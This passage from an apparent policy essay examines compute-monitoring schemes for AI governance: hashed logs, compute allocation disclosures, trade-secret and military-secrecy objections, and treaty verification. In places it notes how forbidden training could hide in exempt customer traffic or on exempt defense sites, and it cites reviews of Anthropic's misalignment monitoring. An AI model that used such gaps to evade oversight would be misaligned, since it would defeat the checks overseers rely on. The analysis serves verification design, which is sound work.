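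Hashed records would limit what a checker sees. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file but does not reveal the file. The company would give the checker a hash of each conversation when it takes place and keep the conversation itself. If the checker later asked for a conversation, the company would produce it, and the checker could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. Anyone with the hash could guess a short message by hashing likely texts until one matched, so the company would have to mix random data into each record before hashing it.

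However, hashing does not solve the storage problem, because the company must keep every conversation for as long as a checker may ask for it. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, except when the law obliges a company to keep it, so a verification law could override a user's request. A person or a program must also process the records the checker picks. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that an answer came from the declared model without revealing the conversation, but producing them still takes far more computing than producing the answer.

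A further option is to exempt customers whose data the company does not keep. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publicly disclose how they divide their compute. The proposed logs would include transcripts, except for customers with zero data retention. Zero data retention is mostly for businesses, so the exemption would help a bank more than a teenager who confides in a chatbot. The log would still record the exempt customer's account key, the time and the amount of text. A checker cannot rerun a conversation that was not kept, which makes exempt traffic a good place to hide forbidden work. The case for narrowing the exemption would grow stronger as more customers chose it.

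## The view that firms' trade secrets bear the main cost

A zero-data-retention contract can keep a bank's conversations out of a verification log, but no such contract covers the research of the company that runs the model. Anyone who checks that company's computing in detail will see its code, experiments and plans. Some therefore hold that oversight does the most harm to trade secrets, because every serious check exposes them and a company cannot undo a leak. AI developers usually make this argument in only a sentence or two, when they explain why they have withheld something.

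### What a thief or a rival would gain

Model weights are the easiest trade secret to put a price on. At 2026 rental prices for computing, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million and produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training.

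The final training run is a small part of the bill, though. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $140 million run would be 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for answering customers and running the experiments researchers use to work out how to train the next model.

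Because of those experiments, a developer may value its training code above its weights. The methods in the code remain useful after the next model has made the weights out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a competitor using last year's methods would pay $420 million for a model that the leader can train for $140 million. A copy of the leader's code would save that competitor $280 million on one run. Experiment logs also record the failures, which nobody can work out by studying the finished model. The data mixture, meaning the proportions of training material such as computer code and scientific text, fits on a single page but may take a great many trial runs to find.

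A company's plans to buy or rent compute are most valuable before it acts on them. In a market where customers struggle to find 64 chips, a supplier that learned a company needed 100,000 could raise its price, and a competitor could try to reserve the chips first.

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a small, independent chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a secret that ten people know has a 1% chance of leaking within the year, and adding 20 auditors raises it to 3%. If 1,000 employees know the secret, the same 20 auditors raise the chance from 63% to 64%. The argument is therefore strong for a company's most closely held facts but weak for anything that circulates among its staff. It gets stronger if spies concentrate on the auditors, as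 Sastry and colleagues feared they would with a regulator that held several companies' secrets.

People who want more oversight also worry about theft. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a rule delays training runs but lets research continue, companies will build up a stock of unused methods that China could steal.

### How much a single total gives away

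Suppose a company reveals only that it trained a model on 100,000 chips for 30 days. A competitor can assume about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip and the usual 40% of peak. Thirty days is 2.6 million seconds, so the run took

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

If the competitor also learns that the company used 15 trillion tokens of data, perhaps from a talkative employee, the rule of six operations per weight for each token gives the size of the model:

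10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²,

or about 1.1 trillion weights. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The formula counts only these "active" weights, so the whole model may be several times larger.) Even without the token count, the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight gives about 900 billion.

The competitor can also estimate what the company pays to serve its customers. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, which for this model is 2.2 × 10¹² operations per token. An H100 working at 40% of its peak would process about 180 tokens a second, or 650,000 an hour. At $2.82 an hour, that comes to a little over $4 per million tokens. Chips usually achieve less than 40% when they generate answers, so the real cost would be higher, but the competitor can compare this minimum with the company's prices.

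Outsiders currently have much less information. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that Epoch AI's indirect estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. With an error of that size in either direction, the model in the example could have anywhere from 37 billion to 33 trillion active weights. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that nobody has published even a crude estimate for almost every leading model of the past year, and that no company has directly reported training compute for any of the leading models. Rivals would therefore learn a lot from an exact total.

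Competitors who knew the model's size and cost would still lack the code and data mixture needed to build it. The calculation is also becoming less reliable, because the six-operations rule describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a lot of compute in later stages, and including it in the total leads to an overestimate of the model's size.

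### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed current proposal for making companies account for their computing comes from the AI Futures Project. Under what Lifland calls "verified compute allocation disclosures", companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. The reports are meant to let companies slow AI research and prove to one another that they are doing so. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing research, short of switching the chips off, depends on such reports, because an auditor who sees only some of a company's chips cannot know how the others are being used.

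Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job, listing the chip-hours it used and other fields that vary with the type of job.

| Log field | Jobs it applies to | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, chip type and time window | All | The size and date of each large job, and the mix of hardware |
| Owner or account key | All | Which research teams get the most compute, and which customers buy the most |
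| Code and datasets | Research and development (R&D) | Training methods and the data mixture |
| Model used | Customer service, internal use, safety monitoring | Which unreleased models exist, and how heavily staff use them |
| Number of tokens | Customer service, internal use, safety monitoring | Sales volume and, with the chip-hours, the cost of each answer |
| Transcript, unless zero data retention applies | Customer service, internal use, safety monitoring | Customers' affairs, and the company's own research |
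| Whether the output feeds into training | Customer service, internal use | Where new training data comes from |
| Links between jobs | R&D, internal use, safety monitoring | How the company organizes its AI agents |

Code and datasets are the most valuable entries. Transcripts of internal use come close, because AI agents now do part of the research. When an agent designs an experiment and discusses the result, its transcript is a readable log of that experiment. Account keys and token counts matter more to a sales department, since together they amount to a list of customers and how much each one uses. Chip types are the least sensitive.

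The company would sort its jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers, and publish only each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. The public would not see the individual entries. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures for a company before and after it slows its research.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
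| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

"Capabilities" R&D is work that makes models more capable, including work that also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen include customer traffic that feeds into training, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

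Along with the shares, the company would publish its method, an estimate of its error, the rates it uses to convert between chip types, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that fall outside capabilities R&D. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company was trying to mislead.

The published shares can reveal sensitive information, because a rival can combine them with a company's spending. At the spring 2026 rent for a B200, $10 billion a quarter pays for about 1.2 million of them around the clock, or roughly three million H100 equivalents. If a company with that budget announced that 64% of its compute went to capabilities R&D, its rivals would know that it had around two million H100 equivalents working on better models, and could see every two weeks whether that number had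 changed. But the categories are broad. Experiments and the final training run both count as capabilities R&D, so the shares might not change when a company starts a new model.

The project descriptions could reveal more. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) excludes narrow product development from capabilities work, so a random sample could include an unannounced product. Westover and Sheffield also mention the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. An auditor could then ignore the content of jobs, but the company would get no credit for moving compute to safety research or to customers. Finer distinctions give the company that credit, but someone has to read the code to apply them.

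Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential. If only auditors saw the shares, a company could still prove that it had slowed down, and rivals would lose most of the benefit of publication. The company would then have to trust the auditors, unless they received only hashes of the records, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes.

### When secrecy protects something other than competition

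Companies also have reasons to hide information that no competitor could use. The American lawyers Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that trade-secret law is becoming a general tool for concealing information. Under the traditional test, a trade secret must, among other things, have economic value to competitors. They collected cases in which the information's link to competition was weak or missing.

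One case concerned the Paycheck Protection Program, which made government loans to businesses during the 2020 pandemic. The Treasury at first refused to name the borrowers. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, called the names proprietary, and companies suggested that competitors could work out salaries from the loans and lure staff away. News organizations sued, and within days the administration agreed to release information on loans above $150,000. In other cases, companies claimed that workplace injury figures and staff diversity data were confidential, or sued whistleblowers who had kept files as evidence of wrongdoing. Governments have refused to hand over the source code of programs they used for deciding on benefits or producing evidence in criminal trials.

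Graves and Katyal sort such claims into three groups: those that obstruct journalists and whistleblowers, those that hide how a government uses private technology, and those that employers use to control information about their workers. They write that claimants too often treat the wish to avoid embarrassment as a property right. They accept that source code, for example, can be a real trade secret, but they consider the public interest in some disclosure too strong to ignore when a state relies on the code to convict someone. Among other remedies, they want courts to make claimants identify exactly what is secret and to look harder at the common claim that a combination of facts is a secret.

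Graves and Katyal's article predates today's AI industry, but the traditional test for trade secrets works well on the proposed logs. Code, data mixtures, experiment records and unreleased models pass easily. Training compute probably passes too, because a rival can combine it with other facts to draw useful inferences. Graves and Katyal distrust this sort of claim, but it is sound here. The case for protecting the share of compute that goes to safety research is much weaker, since a competitor can't copy a method from a percentage and the likeliest harm to a company with a low figure is bad publicity. The case is similarly weak for records of accidents and of rules that staff ignored, except where they describe a flaw that an attacker could still use.

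The case for keeping a trade secret also depends on the secret's age. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes disclosure as a return to older habits. In 2020 OpenAI published the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how compute, data and model design affect performance. Much more money now depends on such facts, so companies have a stronger reason to hide them, but that does not explain why they should hide the same facts about models they have retired.

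### What companies publish and what they withhold

AI companies publish sensitive figures when they have a reason to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document American law requires before a company offers shares to the public. An S-1 must contain audited accounts and describe the risks to the business, although companies may black out contract terms that they treat as confidential and that investors do not need. Going public is voluntary, so Anthropic in effect accepted this exposure in exchange for access to investors' money.

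Anthropic went further, without any legal duty, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that during one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%. These are shares of research compute, not all compute, so they reveal less than Dean and Larsen's categories would. Still, a leading developer has published such percentages, which makes it hard to argue that nobody can do so safely.

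OpenAI followed in November 2026 by publishing the "perplexity" of its models, including one it had not released. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A score of eight means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that competitors could see more clearly from the figures where the company stands, but he considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement and accepts that publishing the figures had a real downside for OpenAI. The figures also reflected well on the company, since they showed a large improvement and a still better model on the way. Companies choose what to volunteer, and OpenAI might have kept worse figures private.

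Assessments by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, show what happens when an outsider helps decide which information to disclose. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's trial assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) omitted information important to its conclusions at the companies' request in only a few places, which it marked. For a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, the company gave METR an internal review, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this.

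In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might act against its wishes. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This counts against the companies' case. These examples might help an attacker, but they would hardly help a rival train a model, and omitting them made the monitoring look stronger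 to the public than it did to the reviewers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, supports the companies better. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a traditional competitive harm. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

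Still, the missing evidence leaves it unclear how much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research came from AI itself. METR estimated AI's share over the past year at 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, because the company would also have given its researchers more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. According to You, Anthropic's total compute spending grows fourfold in a year. If R&D compute grew at the same rate, progress would be 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9 times as fast with no extra labor. The answer matters for policy because a cap on research compute works better if compute drives progress. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how fast Anthropic's research compute grew, which is roughly what an allocation disclosure would contain.

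A company's secrecy rules can also bind the employees who talk to evaluators. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher for telling an evaluator more than its policy allows. The company says it was protecting trade secrets, and the researcher replies that the evaluator needed the information to judge the risk. An outsider who has not seen what the researcher shared cannot tell whether the company was protecting a method or its reputation. Such disputes would be common under an audit scheme, and a company that could settle them by dismissing people would have considerable power over what auditors learned.

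Companies can answer much of this criticism. They have shown evaluators material they would not show the public, and Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A company can consider what rivals already know before it publishes a single figure, but a fixed duty to report every two weeks leaves no room for that judgment. State AI laws let companies redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish.

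Even with these answers, private access keeps the evidence from other researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The science of whether people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence behind a verdict to find the mistakes in it.

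Much of the harm to a company depends on whether its competitors must disclose too. If every leading American developer published its training compute on the same day, each would reveal its own figure but learn the others', and their relative positions might hardly change. Plan A takes mutual disclosure to its limit. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's openness as radical: roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. The United States and China would both have to accept it. A rule that bound only American companies would give their Chinese competitors the same information without requiring them to disclose anything in return.

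## The view that military and intelligence secrets decide whether a treaty is possible

If two rival states open their military computing to each other, each learns where the other is weak, and whichever acts first can exploit it. Companies that publish the same figures on the same day face less risk, because neither can do the other much sudden harm. Some scholars of arms control think the military danger largely explains why governments sign so few treaties limiting weapons. If they are right, the prospects for an AI treaty depend mainly on whether defense ministries can safely let inspectors near their computers.

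In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a mathematical model and historical evidence to argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons because inspections can expose military secrets. Two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce instead of racing. Fear of secret cheating does not explain why they seldom do so, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

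### How much access is enough, and how much is safe

In the model, one state (the Prover) can secretly invest in arms. In each round, the other (the Verifier) can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, or it can instead offer to divide whatever the two are disputing. The Prover chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest. Under a deal, the Prover refrains from arming and the Verifier makes a more generous offer. Both can benefit because neither pays for an arms race.

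A deal with inspections must meet two requirements. The Verifier must be likely enough to catch cheating that the Prover is better off complying. The access must also not help the Verifier so much in a conflict that it would gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum, so a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If satellites and spies already reveal enough to deter cheating, the states do not need inspections. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, there is no maximum, and a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

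A numerical illustration shows how the two limits interact. The numbers are invented, but the conditions are those of Coe and Vaynman. Suppose the disputed prize yields one unit of value per round, and a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now. The prize is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Without a deal, an arms race leaves the Verifier with 5 and the Prover with 4, and wastes 1. A secret attempt to arm costs the Prover 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success per round, and success would double the Prover's 4 to 8. The expected gain from one attempt is

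0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1 = 0.62.

A cheat risks losing the reward for compliance, which can be at most the 1 unit that an arms race would waste. The Prover loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then obvious, or if the attempt fails and the Verifier detects it. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 1 ≥ 0.62,

which requires *d* to be at least 61%. Suppose spies and satellites provide only 30%. The Prover must then open up, which shifts some amount *g* of the expected outcome of a conflict from the Prover to the Verifier. Each side could still walk away. The Verifier could exploit what it has seen, which is worth 0.9 × (5 + *g*). The Prover could shut the doors and arm, which is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.1 = 4.22. Together with the 1 unit from the current round, these options must not add up to more than the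 10 units there are to share:

1 + 0.9 × (5 + *g*) + 4.22 ≤ 10.

This holds only if *g* is at most about 0.31. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how much the Verifier gains from each increase in detection.

| Verifier's gain per extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Most detection that is safe | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 66% | 92% | Yes |
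| 0.10 | 71% | 61% | No |
| 0.15 | 80% | 51% | No |

The values in the second column rise because a Prover whose weaknesses are known has more to gain from new weapons. The weapons and the temptation to cheat are the same in all four rows, which differ only in what else the inspectors see.

Coe and Vaynman's most vivid example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security service that hid the weapons programs and guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but still obstructed visits to those sites, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between the world wars, when Britain opposed inspections that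 would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and in Soviet-American talks throughout the Cold War.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some of the largest arms races, though it didn't necessarily cause that spending. The argument is complicated by the fact that defense ministries, like companies, sometimes call information secret because it is embarrassing. In the mid-1980s, for example, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

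### AI chips in the "dead zone"

In a later study, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to try to predict which technologies pose this problem. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors see when they look. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed character over time.

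Five cases combined low distinguishability with high integration: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that governments try to regulate behavior instead of capabilities.

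Their data leaves out components such as microprocessors, so applying the two variables to AI chips extends their work. Distinguishability is low. An AI data center is easy to recognize, but an army's H100 is identical to a bank's. Both come from the same factories, and an operator can switch a chip from civilian to military work by loading another program. Integration is high because the same kind of chip can sort intelligence reports, plan supply routes, choose advertisements and answer schoolchildren's questions.

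The nuclear case shows that whether states accept inspections depends more on what else an inspection would reveal than on how easily outsiders can tell a facility's purpose. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so its purpose is also hard to tell from outside, yet many states accept intrusive inspections of such plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear work is isolated from other military activity, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. A visit to a large computing cluster could reveal a great deal about both if the armed forces use it to plan operations.

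An AI treaty could avoid part of the problem by limiting every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to tell large training runs from other work, but not military projects from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motorized vehicles instead of trying to count military ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check, but the civilian economy would have lost its trucks and cars. A limit on all large training runs would likewise give up some civilian benefits. It also wouldn't solve the problem of integration, because inspectors would still have to check military computers for forbidden runs.

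### What a rival would learn from military computing

For a government that expects attacks on its data centers, a treaty's list of sites and capacities is also a list of targets. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a strategy in which the United States and China deter each other from seizing a dangerous lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. MAIM's supporters want data centers in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

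States have nevertheless given up comparable information before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellite images and building permits have already revealed much of the same information about large commercial data centers. The loss of secrecy would be greatest for hidden sites and for closed societies, which, as Coe and Vaynman note, have more left to reveal.

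Capacity is more sensitive than location. A rival that knew how many chips a military site had, and how busy they were, would know how much extra work the site could take on in a war. Repair records would show how often the machines fail. If inspectors could also see the type of work, they might learn whether an agency was breaking codes, designing weapons or searching satellite images, and how much effort it put into each.

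Changes in how much a military uses an AI model could reveal its readiness. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American commanders in Operation Epic Fury used Anthropic's model Claude, through a military software platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An hourly record of how much text the model processed would probably have shown the surge in use. If planners had used the same system beforehand, the record might have given the enemy warning of the attack.

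A commercial model has been used in a war, so a treaty can't assume that military AI runs only on military machines. Amazon has operated a cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014. Classified cloud work runs in separate facilities, but less sensitive tasks can run closer to ordinary customers' jobs. Even if each task reveals little, someone with a complete log of them could work out which units are busy and what supplies they are ordering.

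Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors can visit the data centers without seeing the military sites. They rate this highly feasible within one to two years. In the model, separation lowers *g* without making detection harder.

The US Army is moving in the opposite direction. It has chosen two investors to negotiate for commercial data centers on about 1,400 acres of Fort Bliss in Texas and 1,200 acres of Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the developers will give the Army access to computing power in exchange for use of the land. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army invited bids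 for power plants, preferably with data centers, on nine more bases. The leases last 25 years, so they could outlast several rounds of treaty talks.

A data center on a base can have its own fence and entrance, and foreign inspectors have worked on American bases before. At Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, one of the nine bases, international inspectors monitored the destruction of the last declared American chemical weapons in 2023. But the United States was giving up those weapons, while inspectors at an AI data center would be looking at machines that the Army still relied on.

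### Why better analysis may not help

Coe and Vaynman give improved monitoring technology, in the form of satellites, much of the credit for some Cold War agreements. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI makes the benefit of better monitoring less certain. The same analysis that helps a Verifier detect a forbidden training run also helps it learn about the Prover's other activities. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power use, hiring and equipment shipments, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. The Verifier can also store the data and analyze it years later with better systems, so the Prover has to guess what future software will find in it.

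Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare very large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each country fears espionage, so it restricts the data it hands over. This leaves some doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of espionage. "A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement," Daley writes.

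How better analysis technology affects the chance of a treaty depends on what it analyzes. A state is exposed to satellites whether or not it signs, so better analysis of satellite images is no reason to refuse. Only what the Verifier learns from the treaty's own data, alone or combined with other sources, counts against signing. In the numerical illustration, the deal becomes impossible if new software doubles the Verifier's gain per 10 points of detection from 0.05 to 0.10. If better satellite analysis also raises detection without inspections from 30% to 40%, a deal is possible again, but only if total detection is between 68% and 71%. Negotiators would have to hit that narrow range without knowing any of the numbers.

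Daley proposes designing each channel so that the parties can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the other side collected and kept. Daley calls this "filterability" and expects it to slow the cycle but not stop it. Nobody has shown that it works against a determined state.

### Exempting military computing

Governments usually protect military secrets in AI law by exempting military uses. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company operates them, but it does cover systems that also have civilian uses. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defense and lets governments decide whether to apply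 it to the protection of national security, although national security work must still respect international law, including human rights.

An exemption does limited damage to laws like these, which mainly protect people's safety and rights. Those whom military AI affects lose that protection, but the rules for hiring software or medical devices work as before. A treaty that limits how powerful AI becomes is different, because a single forbidden training run can defeat its purpose, and the run can take place on exempt machines. If 1% of the world's AI computing were exempt, or about 200,000 H100 equivalents, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

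10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. A government that wanted to cheat would only have to move the project to a defense site. An honest government would have no way to prove that it had not.

A treaty could narrow the gap by limiting how many chips each side may exempt. A quota of 8,000 H100 equivalents would leave room for some secret work but make a large hidden run slow, since 10²⁶ operations would take about a year. That quota might be too small for a major power, because El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, alone has more than five times that capacity. A larger quota would allow a faster hidden run, and advances in training methods would weaken the protection from any fixed quota.

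Inspectors must also confirm that the exempt sites hold no more chips than the quota allows. They could do this without entering if they tracked every chip from the factory and counted those that went in. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly. As Coe and Vaynman point out, it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. This made sense because a bomb needs nuclear material, which Iran would normally make at the monitored plants. The equivalent for AI is to monitor the chip factories. That would work better for future chips than for the millions already in use, some of which would be missing from any registry.

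Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the reverse arrangement, which would monitor only military AI development and track how much compute each country uses for it. Companies would keep their secrets, but a government could avoid monitoring by having a company develop the AI.

### Refusing a treaty in order to win

This view assumes that governments would sign if inspections kept their secrets safe. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that each side's desire for the best possible outcome competes with the benefits they would share. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a comparison of nuclear and AI verification, Panda and James McKeon (2026) find that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have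 been political, both domestic and international.

Some governments also use arms control to get ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) names advantage as one of three purposes of negotiation, alongside disarmament and stability, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. A government that seeks advantage will try to limit whatever its rival does best and refuse to limit its own strengths. Daley accepts that this could rule out even a treaty that only required warnings. If a large enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the country behind would welcome warnings of its rival's training runs, but the leader would have no reason to give them.

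Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer a deal, because the leader could demand terms that reflected its lead and avoid the expense of a race. The reply is sound within their model, but they assume that both sides know how a conflict would turn out. In the illustration, suppose the Verifier expects 6 from an arms race instead of 5, and the Prover expects 5 instead of 4. Together they expect 11 from a prize worth 10, so no division can satisfy both, even if inspections reveal nothing. Such overconfidence seems likely in a race for superintelligence, since nobody has experienced one and experts disagree about how soon it could end. The leader might also become strong enough to ignore any earlier bargain, which would make the other side doubt its promises from the start.

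The historical evidence supports both explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections for medium-range missiles in the early 1980s but accepted a less revealing version in 1987, which is consistent with exposure having been the obstacle. But Soviet politics had also changed by then, and Vaynman finds in a 2026 book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. On the other hand, Vaynman and Volpe note that the wish for advantage cannot easily explain why states fail to limit weapons that are costly or destabilizing for everyone.

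Governments' stated motives are weak evidence, because a state that wants to win has good reason to claim that inspectors would endanger its secrets. A government's response to an offer of checks that would reveal nothing of military value would be better evidence. It should accept if it feared only exposure, but would look for another objection if it wanted to win.

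## Whether checks can prove compliance without revealing anything else

No method yet exists for checking a whole data center without revealing anything of military value. Researchers are trying to build one, and several published test results in 2026. If they succeed, chatbot users, companies and armies will all have far less to lose from oversight, and it will matter much less whose secrets take priority. Views on compute monitoring diverge first over whether such checks are possible. Shavit's promise of confidentiality assumes that they are, while the argument from military secrecy assumes that inspectors will always see more than they need.

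### One check from start to finish

Suppose a treaty lets a data center answer users' requests but forbids training, and the Verifier wants to confirm that the chips did only what the operator declared. A check by re-execution could go like this:

1. The operator divides the site's work into short segments, such as one batch of answers. It stores the code, model, inputs and results for each segment, and sends the Verifier a hash of them as soon as the segment ends.
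2. Some days later, the Verifier picks segments at random. The hashes stop the operator from altering them first.
3. The operator loads the chosen segments onto a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside.
4. The cluster runs each segment again, compares the result with the stored one and applies the treaty's test, for instance whether the model is on a permitted list.
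5. A device at the exit releases a single answer, pass or fail.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement, in which network taps collect the evidence and isolated computers evaluate it. The design separates the machines that rerun the work from a few very simple devices that hash records, compare results and control what leaves the room. Engineers from both sides could examine every part of these devices, which they could not do with an H100 and its 80 billion transistors.

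The sampling arithmetic for users' conversations applies to these segments too. If a fraction *f* of them breaks the rule, the chance that *n* reruns catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

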